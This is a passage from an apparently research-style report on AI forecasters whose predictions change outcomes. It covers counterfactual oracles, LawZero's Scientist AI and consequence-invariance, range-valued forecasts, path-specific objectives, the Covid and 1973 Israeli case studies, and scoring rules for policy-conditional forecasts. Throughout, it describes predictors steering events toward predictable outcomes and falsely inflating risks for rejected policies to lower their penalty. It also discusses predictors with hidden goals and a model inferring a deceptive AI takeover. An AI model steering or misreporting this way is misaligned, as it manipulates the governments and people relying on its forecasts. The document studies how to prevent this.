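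A government deciding whether to act often needs to know what will happen if it doesn't. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want the predictions to be self-defeating. A forecast of a 70% risk of a bank run has served a ministry well if it leads to a deposit guarantee and the run never happens.

This reply works only if the government does nothing when a forecast goes unread, but governments have other sources of information. Suppose the ministry's own analysts would notice the bank's trouble anyway, and the ministry would then guarantee the deposits, cutting the risk from 70% to 10%. The oracle would correctly forecast 10%. A minister who took this to mean that the bank was safe and cancelled the guarantee would face the 70% risk. The ministry could instead ask the oracle what the risk would be without a guarantee, but forecasts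 for a specified policy have other problems.

### Several predictors at once

Armstrong and O'Rourke warn operators who withhold one predictor's forecast not to put the same question to a second predictor. The first predictor might expect this, and would then forecast what happens after people read the second one's forecast.

Suppose the finance ministry and the central bank each publish forecasts from their own counterfactual oracle, and each independently withholds one forecast in 100. When the ministry withholds a forecast, depositors can still read the central bank's forecast 99% of the time. The ministry's oracle therefore learns how depositors react to the central bank's forecast, and vice versa. If these reactions follow the bank-run curve and the risk of a run with neither forecast published is 30%, the oracles settle either both at about 10% or both at about 88%. The second outcome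 is a panic, even though neither oracle was ever scored on a forecast that anyone read.

The two institutions can fix this by using the same random draw, so that they always withhold their forecasts together. Both oracles then learn to forecast 30%. A government can impose this rule on its own agencies, but not on foreign governments, commercial forecasters or prediction markets.

As long as each oracle treats the other's forecast as fixed, this kind of leakage leads to self-consistent forecasts, not deliberate steering. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) raises the possibility that models trained in similar ways will predict that their forecasts will match. An oracle that predicted its twin would announce the same forecast could again improve its score by choosing the more predictable outcome. The paper concludes that the predictor probably has to describe a world with no powerful AI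 systems. That would remove the problem, but the forecast would be of little use to a government whose banks, rivals and citizens all use AI.

### The cost of withholding a warning

Random withholding sometimes deprives a government of a warning it needs. Suppose the ministry issues a guarantee only when the predictor advises it, and the guarantee cuts the risk of a bank run from 70% to 10%. Over 100 such crises, withholding one forecast in 20 causes three extra runs on average. Withholding one in 100 reduces this to 0.6, but the predictor then learns from one crisis instead of five. A government is unlikely to accept any withholding of warnings about an attack on the country.

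The ministry could withhold routine forecasts and always read the important ones. Training would still not reward the predictor for steering events in a crisis, but it would not reward accuracy there either. Christiano's argument would no longer apply, because the training cases would differ from the forecasts the ministry reads. A better compromise is to train the predictor mainly on past questions and withhold just enough new forecasts to detect when it has become less reliable.

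Another option is to show the government every forecast but have the predictor make each one as if nobody would read it. In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, the forecast is withheld only in the world model that the system uses to choose its answer. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) similarly suggests asking for the probability of an event assuming the answer is deleted immediately. The government then receives every warning, but it has no withheld forecasts with which to check whether the predictor is right about what happens when a forecast goes unread.

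*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* also warns that if the assumption contradicts the predictor's training data, the probability is undefined and any answer could seem valid. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, would instead ask what would happen if the predictor gave a particular answer. They say that evaluating such hypotheticals accurately is an open problem. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, take some inspiration from earlier work on counterfactual designs but rely mainly on changing how the predictor is trained.

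### Rare withholding and strange worlds

Requiring a model to assume that its forecast was ignored can also distort the forecast if the government hardly ever ignores its predictor. *Conditioning Predictive Models* points out that people are unlikely to ignore a powerful predictor, so the model may infer that something strange has happened. In the paper's most alarming example, the model concludes that a deceptive AI system has already taken over, and its forecast describes that world.

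Suppose a disaster, such as a coup, prevents one forecast in 10,000 from being read and raises the risk of a bank run from 30% to 95%. If the ministry also withholds one forecast in 20 at random, disasters account for only 0.2% of unread forecasts, and the predictor still predicts a risk of about 30%. If the ministry withholds only one in 100,000, disasters account for 91% of unread forecasts, and the predictor predicts 89%.

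*Conditioning Predictive Models* recommends that people commit in advance to letting a truly random number generator decide whether they ignore a forecast. The predictor can then attribute an ignored forecast to chance, which is an ordinary explanation. This helps a great deal, but the predictor may still assign some probability to someone having tampered with the generator. Tampering becomes a more plausible explanation the rarer withholding is, so a ministry makes the problem worse if it withholds very few forecasts to avoid missing warnings.

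### Which government questions suit the design

The design suits questions about facts that already exist, such as whether a rival state has a hidden uranium enrichment plant. A forecast cannot change the answer, but it can change what the government finds out. A forecast of 80% may prompt a search that discovers the plant, while a forecast of 5% may mean that nobody looks. Scoring only withheld forecasts removes this effect too. The truth must still emerge eventually, because the predictor learns only from answers that the scoring program can check. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work, which is useful only if someone tests the treatment when the forecast is withheld.

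Scoring predictors only on unread forecasts also works well for forecasts of what will happen without intervention, provided that the government would not have acted on other information. The 2014 projection of Ebola cases without further intervention was a forecast of this kind, and it did not need to remain accurate after governments had read it.

A counterfactual oracle could also save officials work. *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* describes a contest for the best questions to ask one, in which the winning ideas were to ask what people would have achieved if they had done a difficult task themselves. A ministry could ask what grade its inspectors would give a bank after a three-month examination. One time in 20, it would withhold the forecast, have the inspectors carry out the examination, and score the forecast against their grade. The other 19 times, it would read the forecast and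 skip the examination.

The design is a poor choice when the government wants to know the effect of its own statements, such as how depositors will respond to a published warning or how a rival will react to an accusation. It is also of little use for very rare events. A country that faces one nuclear crisis every ten years and withholds one forecast in 20 would wait about 200 years on average to score one forecast of such a crisis.

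## Predictors trained without regard to their own effects

Random withholding removes the reward for steering because nobody reads the forecasts that count towards the predictor's score. Developers could instead let people read every forecast and never train the predictor on what those forecasts cause. LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025, is designing a system called Scientist AI on this principle. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the danger of steering with a Brazilian footballer who wants to make a correct prediction about the World Cup. The player can forecast that Brazil will lose and then throw the game.

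### What the predictor learns from

The core of Scientist AI is a predictor, Q, that takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. Bengio and colleagues would train Q on a fixed set of records that predate all its forecasts. Each record is either a fact, such as a measurement or a proven theorem, or a note of who said what and when. A minister's claim that a bank is sound would enter the data as "the minister said on 3 March that the bank was sound". Q would then have to estimate the probability that the bank was sound.

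Suppose that 20% of banks are in trouble, and that ministers publicly vouch for 90% of troubled banks but only 30% of sound ones. Out of 100 banks, ministers vouch for 18 troubled ones and 24 sound ones. A minister's statement should therefore raise the probability that a bank is in trouble from 20% to 43%. A predictor that took the statement as fact would lower that probability instead.

The training target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that an ideal reasoner would reach by starting from a given prior and updating on the records. The training penalty is zero only if all the predictor's answers match this target. Training must also be consequence-invariant, meaning that no signal may reward or select a predictor because of what its forecasts bring about. This excludes reinforcement learning on outcomes that the forecasts influenced. It also excludes choosing between saved versions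 of the predictor by their accuracy after release, a form of selection that produced steering in experiments by Krueger and colleagues. Stop-gradient training on live questions, by contrast, uses outcomes the forecasts have influenced but ignores that influence.

### Forecasting the effects of a forecast

The predictor can still answer questions about its own effects. Bengio and colleagues have it treat a released forecast as an intervention, a change someone makes from outside, rather than as evidence about the past.

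For example, suppose that past forecasters announced a 70% risk only for banks that were already very weak, and that 90% of those banks had runs. A 70% forecast in the records is then good evidence that a bank was weak. But releasing a 70% forecast today can change only what happens next, not the quality of the bank's existing loans. On the bank-run curve, it leads to a 72% risk. A predictor that treated the two cases alike might give 90%.

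Developers could teach the predictor about such effects by setting up small, harmless situations in which forecasts influence outcomes and adding the results to the training data. The design assumes that the causes of future events have also operated in the past. That is plausible for physics, but a country that has never acted on an AI forecast of a bank run has few records of how depositors react to such a forecast.

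### Choosing which forecast to release

Ordinary code outside the predictor, which Bengio and colleagues call the scaffold, decides what to release. Let y be the event, x the available information and q a possible forecast. The scaffold looks for a forecast that satisfies

q = Q(y | x, do(release q)).

The right-hand side is the probability that the predictor assigns to the event if someone releases the forecast q. If the predictor models the bank-run curve accurately, this probability is f(q), so forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% all satisfy the condition.

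The scaffold chooses between the forecasts using criteria that people wrote in advance and auditors can check. For example, it may select the forecast with the lowest predicted probability of a harmful event. Under this rule, if the designers have listed bank runs as harmful, it releases the forecast that gives a 10% chance of a bank run.

A guardrail then compares the odds of harm if the system gives the forecast with the odds if it gives none. Suppose again that the risk of a run without a forecast is 30%, or odds of 3 to 7. A forecast of 60% would multiply those odds by 3.5, and one of 90% would multiply them by 21, so a guardrail that allows the odds to double at most would block both. It would allow the 10% forecast, which lowers the risk.

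Under this check, withholding a forecast is the safe option. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that withholding one is sometimes risky and say such cases need separate analysis. Withholding a warning of an attack is an obvious example. A ministry that knows how the guardrail works may also infer from a missing forecast that the bank is fragile.

Sometimes no forecast is self-consistent, and the scaffold may then release the one closest to the risk it produces. This rule works badly for the ministry that guarantees deposits only if the forecast is at least 50%, which cuts the risk of a run from 70% to 10%. A forecast of 50% triggers the guarantee, so it is 40 points above the resulting risk. A forecast of 49% doesn't, so it is only 21 points below the resulting risk, the smallest gap for any whole percentage. The rule would therefore choose 49%, which leaves the bank seven times as likely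 to suffer a run as a forecast of 50% would.

### The random walk

Bengio and colleagues also define consequence-invariance mathematically, using relabellings of the possible futures. Each relabelling leaves the past unchanged and swaps each future with one that was equally likely beforehand. A predictor is consequence-invariant if relabelling the questions in the same way does not change its answers. Its answers therefore cannot be biased toward one of two futures that differ only in their labels.

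In one example, a number moves up or down by one at each step. The chance that it moves up equals the chance the predictor forecasts publicly, but is limited to between 25% and 75%. Every forecast from 25% to 75% is therefore self-consistent, and accuracy does not determine which one to release.

A predictor could use this freedom to steer the number to 5 by forecasting a 75% chance of an upward move whenever the number was below 5 and a 25% chance whenever it was above. Each forecast would be correct, so checking forecasts against results would not reveal the steering.

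The relevant relabelling swaps up and down, so 3 becomes −3. The probabilities that a consequence-invariant predictor gives for an upward move at 3 and at −3 must therefore add up to 100%.

| What the predictor does | Upward forecast at −3 | Upward forecast at 3 | Sum | Consequence-invariant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always forecasts 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% | Yes |
| Steers towards 5 | 75% | 75% | 150% | No |
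| Steers towards 0 | 75% | 25% | 100% | Yes |

The definition rules out steering towards 5 from both sides, but it allows steering towards zero, because zero is its own mirror image. If the number starts at zero and the predictor steers it towards zero, it is exactly zero after 100 steps about 67% of the time, compared with 8% if the predictor always forecasts 50%.

In a second example, the number moves around a ring, like the hour hand of a clock, from a starting position chosen at random after the predictor's release. All positions are then equivalent, so a consequence-invariant predictor cannot steer the number towards any particular one.

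The protection the definition gives depends on how many such symmetries the world has. Bengio and colleagues call this a critical caveat but do not analyse it. They note that swapping an event for its opposite is rarely enough, because the relabelling must preserve the logic of the whole world. A bank run has many effects that a calm month does not, so the two are hardly symmetrical, and the definition may offer little protection against a predictor that favours one of them. The informal rule against training on consequences still applies, but it is unclear how closely it matches the mathematical definition.

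### The safety bound

The main theorem gives an upper bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. A predictor counts as dangerous if releasing its forecasts, with the guardrail in place, would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount compared with releasing nothing.

The chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most the product of two numbers. The first is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones that fit the training target about equally well. The second is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. For example, if at most one in a billion such predictors is dangerous and training can multiply that share by at most 1,000, the chance is at most one in a million.

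The proof is a few lines of algebra, so the argument depends on whether the two numbers are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that the share is tiny because serious harm usually requires many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 messages to each of 100 users to cause such harm. If 1% of predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is 10^−20,000. The calculation is only illustrative, since real errors are rarely independent.

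When a predictor advises a government, a single error may be enough to cause a disaster. In the first-strike example, one forecast that rises from 40% to 60% starts a war. If 1% of predictors make that error, 1% are dangerous. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) acknowledges that its argument does not cover one-off honest mistakes, and describes the argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. The theorem therefore protects better against a long campaign of deception than against one disastrous forecast.

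The argument that training will not greatly increase the share of dangerous predictors relies on consequence-invariance. Without a signal about consequences, training could favour dangerous predictors only if danger were correlated with something training rewards, such as accuracy. A discussion of *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* bears on whether danger and accuracy would be correlated. One commenter pointed out that developers normally fit a model to past observations rather than starting with a goal-seeking agent and making it predict. The reply was that the model that fits the data best is likely to be goal-seeking, because goal-seeking is a more general method than a collection of rules of thumb.

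Bengio and colleagues expect that a predictor with hidden goals would either reveal them in its written explanations, which auditors can read, or make systematic errors that training penalises. They concede that a predictor might have beliefs it cannot put into words. Experiments that find many dangerous predictors fitting the target equally well could show that such predictors are common, but finding none would not prove that they are rare.

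The theorem also depends on some assumptions that the people who build and run the system must make sure hold. The prior and the records must be neutral, and a perfectly honest predictor must be safe with the guardrail in place. Many releases that are each acceptable could together cause serious harm, so designers would have to check their combined effect.

### From the argument to a working adviser

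No government can use Scientist AI yet. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published on 10 November 2026, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. They will first be used to monitor other AI systems and block harmful actions, not to forecast crises. The full design also requires training a predictor from scratch, whereas the AI systems that now match superforecasters start from general language models. A government therefore cannot build the predictor by modifying a forecaster it already has.

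A buyer would also find it hard to verify that training was consequence-invariant. Bengio and colleagues accept that the property is difficult to certify from a system's answers alone. Inspectors would need the training code, the data and the records of how developers chose between versions. A ministry could require access to these in its contract.

The safety result covers a single predictor, but governments have several agencies and many rivals. Suppose a finance ministry and a central bank each use their own system, and depositors react to the average of the two forecasts. If the ministry releases a risk forecast of 10% and the central bank releases one of 90%, the average is 50% and the actual risk becomes 47.6%. Each forecast would have been correct if both agencies had released it, but instead both are wrong by about 40 points. To avoid this, the agencies would have to agree on a forecast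 before either released one.

Selection for steering could also return between training runs, even if every run followed the rules, because people decide which designs to keep. If a ministry tried each design in a different region and kept the one with the best record, it could favour steering, as in the earlier example of two suppliers. The ministry could prevent this by comparing designs only on old questions whose answers the forecasts could not have changed. Outcomes that follow a forecast may also enter the next predictor's training data as ordinary observations, but that alone does not reward the new predictor for causing them.

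### Who chooses between honest forecasts

When each of several forecasts would come true if issued, choosing the least harmful one is also choosing which future to bring about. The scaffold makes that choice explicit, which is better than leaving it to a predictor's hidden preferences. But Bengio and colleagues leave it to the designers to define harm, which is a question of values.

A reasonable-sounding definition of harm can have terrible results. Suppose two hostile governments use the same system and, as in the earlier example, a forecast of either a 5% or a 100% risk of enemy attack would prove accurate. If officials define the harm as war, the scaffold releases the 5% forecast. If they define it as the enemy striking while their own forces wait, the scaffold releases the 100% forecast. Their forces would then strike at once, which would avoid the harm as defined but make war certain.

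A government could also list a peaceful protest as a harm to avoid. If a forecast of either a small or a large crowd would come true once published, the scaffold would publish the small one, which would keep people at home. Auditors could confirm that the code followed its written criteria, but not that the criteria were good. As one safeguard, a legislature could approve the criteria, which can usually be public even when the forecasts must stay secret.

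Fornasiere and colleagues mention a rule of choosing the least committal forecast, regardless of its consequences. If this means the forecast closest to 50%, the rule selects 60% on the bank-run curve. Banks would then suffer six times as many runs as they would with the 10% forecast, which a rule meant to prevent runs would select.

### Reporting a range instead

Heitzig would have the system report a set of probabilities determined by a fixed rule, so the system has nothing to choose.

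If a forecast is a set of probabilities, a weak requirement would be that the event's probability, once people have read the forecast, lies inside the set. The range from 0% to 100% always satisfies this and is useless. Heitzig proposes a stronger requirement because readers may narrow the set. Someone who hears "10% to 50%" may settle on "10% to 20%" and act on that. The set must contain exactly the probabilities that could result from a reader adopting some part of it, or none of it, as if the system had refused to answer.

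The rule is to report the smallest set that meets this requirement. Enlarging a set can add possible reactions but never removes any, so a theorem by Bronisław Knaster and Alfred Tarski guarantees that a smallest such set exists. Their theorem, unlike Grunberg and Modigliani's from 1954, does not require the reaction function to be continuous.

When a higher forecast always makes the event more likely, an answer that has to be an unbroken range is simple to calculate. The calculation starts from the baseline, the probability of the event if the system gives no answer, and then follows the same path as repeated retraining. The range covers all the values on that path and the limit they approach.

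On the bank-run curve, retraining that starts at 50% approaches 10%. The range depends heavily on the baseline, and a baseline of 50% gives a range of 10% to 50%.

| Risk of a run if the system gives no answer | Reported range |
|---|---|
| 5% | 5% to 10% |
| 30% | 10% to 30% |
| 50% | 10% to 50% |
| 59% | 10% to 59% |
| 61% | 61% to 90% |
| 70% | 70% to 90% |

If the baseline rises from 59% to 61%, the range no longer includes a calm outcome. The system must therefore estimate the baseline very accurately when it is near an unstable fixed point. None of the ranges in the table includes both 10% and 90%, so a ministry with a baseline of 50% would not learn that a forecast of 90% could also come true.

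Heitzig offers a second rule that includes the baseline and every self-consistent forecast. On the bank-run curve, it gives a range of 10% to 90% for every baseline between those values. This range is more complete but is of little use to a ministry. Heitzig calls the choice between the two rules a real modelling decision, so people still have some discretion even though the system has none.

### When the range is wrong

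The simple calculation assumes that the reaction function has no jumps and that a higher forecast never makes the event less likely. The bank-run curve falls very slightly for forecasts below 0.7%, but this does not affect the ranges in the table. The calculation also assumes that people react to an announced range as they would to some single forecast within it. If depositors who hear "10% to 50%" react as they would to 30%, the risk becomes 24.6%, which is inside the range. If they conclude that officials have lost control and the risk rises to 70%, the reported range is wrong.

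In Heitzig's example about a startup's success, uncertainty does unsettle people. If the system may report any set of values, the answer is a range from 10% to about 26% plus scattered values up to 40%, which would be awkward to put in a briefing. Requiring an unbroken range avoids the scattered values, but the simple calculation no longer applies.

The assumption about higher forecasts often fails because governments take precautions that lower the risk. Suppose again that the risk of a coup is 30% without a forecast and that every ten-point rise in the forecast cuts that risk by 2.5 points. The self-consistent forecast is 24%, but a range from 24% to the 30% baseline would exclude the 22.5% risk that results from announcing 30%. If the reaction to a range stays within the reactions to single forecasts in that range, Heitzig's rule gives 22.5% to 30%.

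For the ministry with a 50% threshold, a baseline of 70% gives a range of 10% to 70%. This range contains both possible outcomes, but the minister cannot tell from it that the guarantee makes the difference between them. It is also unclear whether a range that spans the threshold should trigger the guarantee. A cautious ministry could act on the upper end, but then the system has to account for that in its predictions.

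Heitzig's rule could serve as one of the scaffold's written criteria. The predictor would estimate the risk after each possible report, and a separate search would find the range. Training would reward only the accuracy of the estimates, provided no signal from the search reached the predictor. But a system observes only what happens after the report it releases, and Heitzig does not say how it should learn the effects of the others.

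### Blocking one causal route

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, by Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), addresses the same problem for AI systems that act and learn from the results. The designer identifies a "delicate" part of the world, such as a user's opinions, that the system should not use to increase its reward. Training then excludes the effects an action has through that part.

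For a bank-run forecaster, the delicate part would be the depositors' reaction. The forecast affects the squared-error score directly, because the scoring program compares it with the outcome, and indirectly, by changing what depositors do. The designer blocks the indirect route by holding depositors' behaviour at what it would have been under a default forecast, so the best forecast is the risk under that default. If the default is to release nothing, the risk is 30% and the forecaster announces 30%, as a counterfactual oracle would. If the default is to announce 70%, the risk is about 72% and the forecaster announces 72%. The answer therefore depends heavily on the designer's choice of default, as it does on the baseline in Heitzig's method.

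Blocking the route removes the forecaster's incentive to influence depositors, but its forecasts could still start a panic. The method therefore suits things that are unlikely to be harmed unless a system is trying to change them, which may include a voter's long-held opinions but not confidence in a weak bank. Farquhar and co-authors also distinguish their aim from training a system to keep the delicate part unchanged. A system with that goal would have an incentive to stop people from changing their own minds.

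Scientist AI's training rules keep a released forecast from affecting the predictor by any route, including routes the designers never thought of, so the predictor learns nothing from its forecasts until the next training run. With a path-specific objective, a forecaster can keep learning from live crises, but its designers must know how its forecasts affect events and estimate what would have happened if one route had been blocked. A ministry's forecast can reach depositors through officials, journalists or foreign governments, and any route the designers miss can still reward the forecaster for steering events.

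## Warnings that governments heed and forecasts for each policy option

A government that heeds a warning may prevent the event, and the forecaster then looks wrong. Removing the reward for steering events does not solve this problem, because an honest warning can change events as much as a dishonest one.

### The projection of 510,000 deaths

On 16 March 2020, researchers at Imperial College London projected that Covid-19 could kill about 510,000 people in Great Britain. Their *Report 9* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020) simulated how people would infect each other at home, school, work and elsewhere, and estimated deaths under several policies. The figures below assume that each infected person would infect 2.4 others if nobody took precautions.

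| Policy | Projected deaths in Great Britain |
|---|---|
| No measures and no change in behaviour | 510,000 |
| Isolation of the sick, household quarantine, distancing for people over 70 | About 250,000 |
| Isolation of the sick, household quarantine, distancing for everyone | 85,000–98,000 |
| The same, with schools and universities closed | 8,700–39,000 |

The British government introduced advisory restrictions the same day and a compulsory lockdown on 23 March, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*. The UK death toll had passed 40,000 by June. Critics compared actual deaths with the projections for an epidemic without strict measures and called the model too pessimistic.

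van Basshuysen, White and colleagues (2021), in *Three Ways in Which Pandemic Models May Perform a Pandemic*, reply that the figure of 510,000 described what would happen if nobody intervened. Acting on it made that many deaths less likely without making the projection false. A fairer test would compare the death toll with the projection for the policy that the government adopted.

Even that test is hard to carry out. The projections of 8,700 to 39,000 deaths cover two years and assume that distancing and closures begin whenever weekly new intensive-care cases pass a set threshold, from 60 to 400. The actual toll passed 39,000 within months. Either the model was too optimistic or the government acted later than the model assumed, and it is impossible to tell which from the death toll alone.

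The projections may have influenced the government's scientific advisers, ministers and the public. The advisers had been offering ministers a range of measures, but on 18 March, two days after they first discussed the Imperial paper, they recommended closing schools immediately. Ministers abandoned their earlier strategy and adopted most of the measures the Imperial team recommended. Van Basshuysen and colleagues consider a direct effect on the public more speculative, because people who stayed at home may have been responding to news of rising infections instead.

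Estimates of how many lives the response saved vary widely. Imperial researchers later put the number at 470,000 in the United Kingdom, according to Pulse's *Lockdown stopped 470k Covid-19 deaths in UK, say researchers*. An opinion article in UnHerd (2025) cites a review of many studies which found that lockdowns cut Covid deaths by about 3% on average. The official inquiry said that locking down a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England. Johnston (2026), in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*, reports that this figure came from modelling by Ferguson's team, and that two critics accused the inquiry of treating it as fact. A government assessing a forecaster should get its estimate of what would otherwise have happened from someone else.

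### The Israeli mobilisation of May 1973

In April 1973 Israel received warnings that Egypt and Syria might attack within a month. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, reported these warnings to ministers but did not expect a war. David Elazar, the chief of staff, disagreed and ordered a partial mobilisation of the reserves, and no attack followed.

*Surprise Attack* (Chorev, 1996) reports that critics called the mobilisation costly and unnecessary. When no attack came, Israeli leaders also became more confident that Egypt would not fight until it could neutralise Israel's air force. By the autumn, Zeira was more concerned with avoiding another expensive alert than looking for signs of war. Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October, before Israel had mobilised most of its reserves.

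Historians dispute whether the mobilisation prevented a war in May. The usual view in Israel and the West is that it did. *The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception* (2013) uses minutes of government and military meetings to argue that Israeli leaders did not think war was imminent, and that they called up reserves for an Independence Day parade. A newspaper column, QOSHE's *How onetime rising star Eli Zeira's successive miscalculations cost his country* (2025), states that President Sadat of Egypt intended to attack in May but postponed the war because Syria was waiting for Soviet weapons. If so, the warnings were accurate, the mobilisation made no difference, and Zeira was right by luck.

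### Grading a warning after the government has acted

Officials who heed a warning can easily misjudge the analyst who gave it. Suppose one analyst puts the risk of an attack at 60% without mobilisation and 10% with it, while another puts it at 5% either way. The government mobilises and no attack comes. The first analyst gave a 90% chance of no attack after mobilisation and the second gave 95%, so the result is almost no evidence about which of them is better. An official who trusted them equally beforehand should now favour the second by only 51% to 49%.

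If the official remembers only the first analyst's figure of 60%, that forecast seems to have given the calm a 40% chance. The official will then favour the second analyst by 70% to 30%. After four such episodes, the official would be 97% confident in the second analyst, when the evidence justifies only 55%. The next warning from the first analyst would probably have little effect.

Something like this may have happened in Britain in autumn 2020, when ministers refused a short lockdown that their scientific advisers were calling for. Van Basshuysen and colleagues suggest that scepticism about the Imperial projections was one possible reason.

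One proposal is to judge pandemic models partly by whether their influence was beneficial. By the same standard, a doctor who warns a smoker of a heart attack has done well if the patient stops smoking and stays healthy. Under this proposal, the judgement should come only after the model has had its influence, and it should not affect how anyone builds or chooses a model, because modellers might otherwise adjust their results to produce the policy they want.

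That separation would be hard to maintain with an AI forecaster. If a ministry renews contracts with the suppliers whose warnings had the best effects, or developers use the ministry's assessments of those effects in training, the assessments become a reward for steering. The ministry could still use them to decide how to present forecasts to officials and the public, provided they do not influence which forecaster it keeps.

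### What a single number leaves out

A forecast that mentions no policy combines a judgement about the danger with a guess about what the government will do. If r₀ is the risk without action, r₁ is the risk with action, and g is the chance that the government acts, the forecast is

g × r₁ + (1 − g) × r₀.

The bank faces a 70% risk of a run without a guarantee and a 10% risk with one. A forecaster who thinks the ministry is 75% likely to issue the guarantee will announce a 25% risk. Another who agrees about the bank but thinks the ministry is only 25% likely to act will announce 55%. As with the oracle's forecast of 10%, a reassuring figure may lead the minister to drop the guarantee that made the figure low.

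The remedy is to ask for a conditional forecast for each policy option, meaning a forecast that assumes the government chooses that option. The forecaster would then give a risk of 70% without a guarantee and 10% with one. Conditional forecasts also help the ministry that guarantees deposits only when the forecast risk is at least 50%, for which no single forecast was self-consistent. If the ministry applies its threshold to the forecast without a guarantee, it sees a 70% risk, issues the guarantee and then faces the 10% risk forecast for that option.

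A conditional forecast predicts what will happen under a given policy, so it can't change its own accuracy by influencing which policy the government chooses. But the public can still react to the numbers. Ferguson and colleagues assumed that 70% of households would comply with isolation of the sick and 50% with quarantine. If a frightening projection made more people comply, each policy would work better than forecast.

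A conditional forecast can also be accurate and still mislead. Suppose that half of all banks are weak, and that a guarantee cuts the risk of a run from 70% to 30% at weak banks and from 4% to 2% at sound ones. The ministry has secret inspection reports, so it guarantees 90% of the weak banks but only 10% of the sound ones. Runs then occur at 27% of the guaranteed banks and 11% of the others. A forecaster who has not seen the inspection reports could correctly predict both figures, and a minister might conclude from them that guarantees cause runs. To avoid this, the ministry can share its information with the forecaster and ask what each policy would cause, regardless of why the ministry might choose it.

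### Why a forecaster may misreport the rejected options

Once the government chooses a policy, nobody can observe what would have happened under the others. Scoring a forecaster on accuracy therefore doesn't penalize false forecasts about rejected policies, so the forecaster can use such forecasts to influence the choice.

Suppose another bank has a 20% risk of a run without a guarantee and a 2% risk with one. The guarantee is expensive, so the ministry will issue it only if it cuts the risk by at least 30 percentage points.

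| Forecast without a guarantee | Forecast with a guarantee | Ministry's choice | Expected squared-error penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (honest) | 2% | No guarantee | 0.160 |
| 40% (false) | 2% | Guarantee | 0.020 |

By doubling the risk it reports for the bank without a guarantee, the forecaster cuts its expected penalty by almost 90%. The ministry pays for a guarantee it would not otherwise have wanted. The bank probably survives, so the record looks the same as it would after a justified warning.

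A forecaster can also make a government give up on its better option too early. *Joint Scoring Rules* describes a simple case from *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (Othman and Sandholm, 2010) that can be applied to diplomacy. Suppose a government wants a ceasefire, and sending a mediator has a 50% chance of achieving one, while imposing sanctions has a 25% chance. If the forecasts are honest, the government sends the mediator, and the forecaster's expected penalty on the logarithmic score is 0.69. If the forecaster falsely gives mediation a 20% chance, the government imposes sanctions. The expected penalty falls to 0.56 because the outcome is easier to predict, but the chance of a ceasefire has halved.

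Othman and Sandholm proved that this problem has no general solution if there is one forecaster, the government always takes the option with the best forecast, and the scoring rule is symmetric. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so its designer does not have to decide which ones are good.

The forecaster and the government often benefit from the same policy. If guarantees were free, the ministry would always choose the lowest risk, and a 2% risk is better for the bank and easier to predict than a 20% risk. Their interests conflict when reducing the risk is expensive, or when the best available policy leaves the outcome uncertain and a worse one makes disaster almost inevitable.

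### Letting a lottery make some decisions

*Decision markets with good incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) shows that a government can obtain honest forecasts for every option if every option has some chance of being chosen. The government announces how the forecasts will determine these chances, draws the policy at random, and divides the forecaster's penalty by the probability of the policy drawn. If φ(a) is the probability of choosing policy a, and L(a) is the expected penalty for the forecast about that policy, the total expected penalty is

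Σ φ(a) × L(a)/φ(a) = Σ L(a).

The probabilities cancel out, so the forecaster cannot gain by changing them and does best by giving an honest forecast for each policy. In the guarantee example, honest forecasts have a total expected penalty of 0.18. Reporting 40% instead of 20% for the bank without a guarantee raises the penalty to 0.22, no matter how much the false forecast changes the ministry's choice.

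The chance of choosing an unwanted policy can be very small, but it cannot be zero. If a government gave a first strike a 1% chance in every crisis, the probability of at least one strike in 50 crises would be about 40%. No responsible government would accept that risk. Even when the decision concerns a bank, a minister would have to tell depositors that they lost their savings because the policy was chosen by lottery.

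A government would also struggle to keep its promise to follow the lottery when the lottery picked a policy that officials didn't want. If they drew again every time this happened, that policy would never be carried out, and the forecaster could misreport its effects without penalty. Small probabilities also make learning slow. A policy with a 1% chance is picked once in 100 crises on average, and the forecaster's penalty is then 100 times the usual size, so one unlucky outcome can outweigh years of good forecasts.

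Randomisation is much more practical for small, repeated decisions, such as which unemployed people get training or which firms get a tax inspection. Governments already run randomised trials of such policies. Random assignment also prevents misleading comparisons like the one between guaranteed and unguaranteed banks, because secret information no longer determines which cases get which policy.

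### Paying for good results

A government that refuses to randomise can still get a good recommendation. *Joint Scoring Rules* describes a proposal by Oesterheld and Conitzer (2020) in which the expert chooses the policy and receives a reward proportional to how well things turn out for the government.

Suppose the ministry values avoiding a run at 100 and the guarantee costs 30. For the bank with risks of 20% and 2%, the expected cost is 20 without a guarantee and 32 with one, so the expert earns most by advising against it. For the bank with risks of 70% and 10%, the expected costs are 70 and 40, so the expert earns most by recommending a guarantee. In both cases, this is the advice the ministry would want.

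However, this reward gives the expert no reason to state the probabilities accurately, and ministers often need them for other decisions. The government must also put a value on every outcome, which is difficult for a bank run and far harder for a war. An AI system with this reward would have an explicit incentive to prevent runs by any available means, including hiding bad news from depositors. The scheme can also fail if the outcome affects the government's ability to report it honestly. For example, a minister whose career depends on a rescue may declare it a success even if it failed.

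### Two predictors in competition

Hudson designed the zero-sum competition in *Joint Scoring Rules* for choices between policies, where it can remove the predictors' incentive to influence the decision. With two predictors, each one's score is the other's penalty minus its own.

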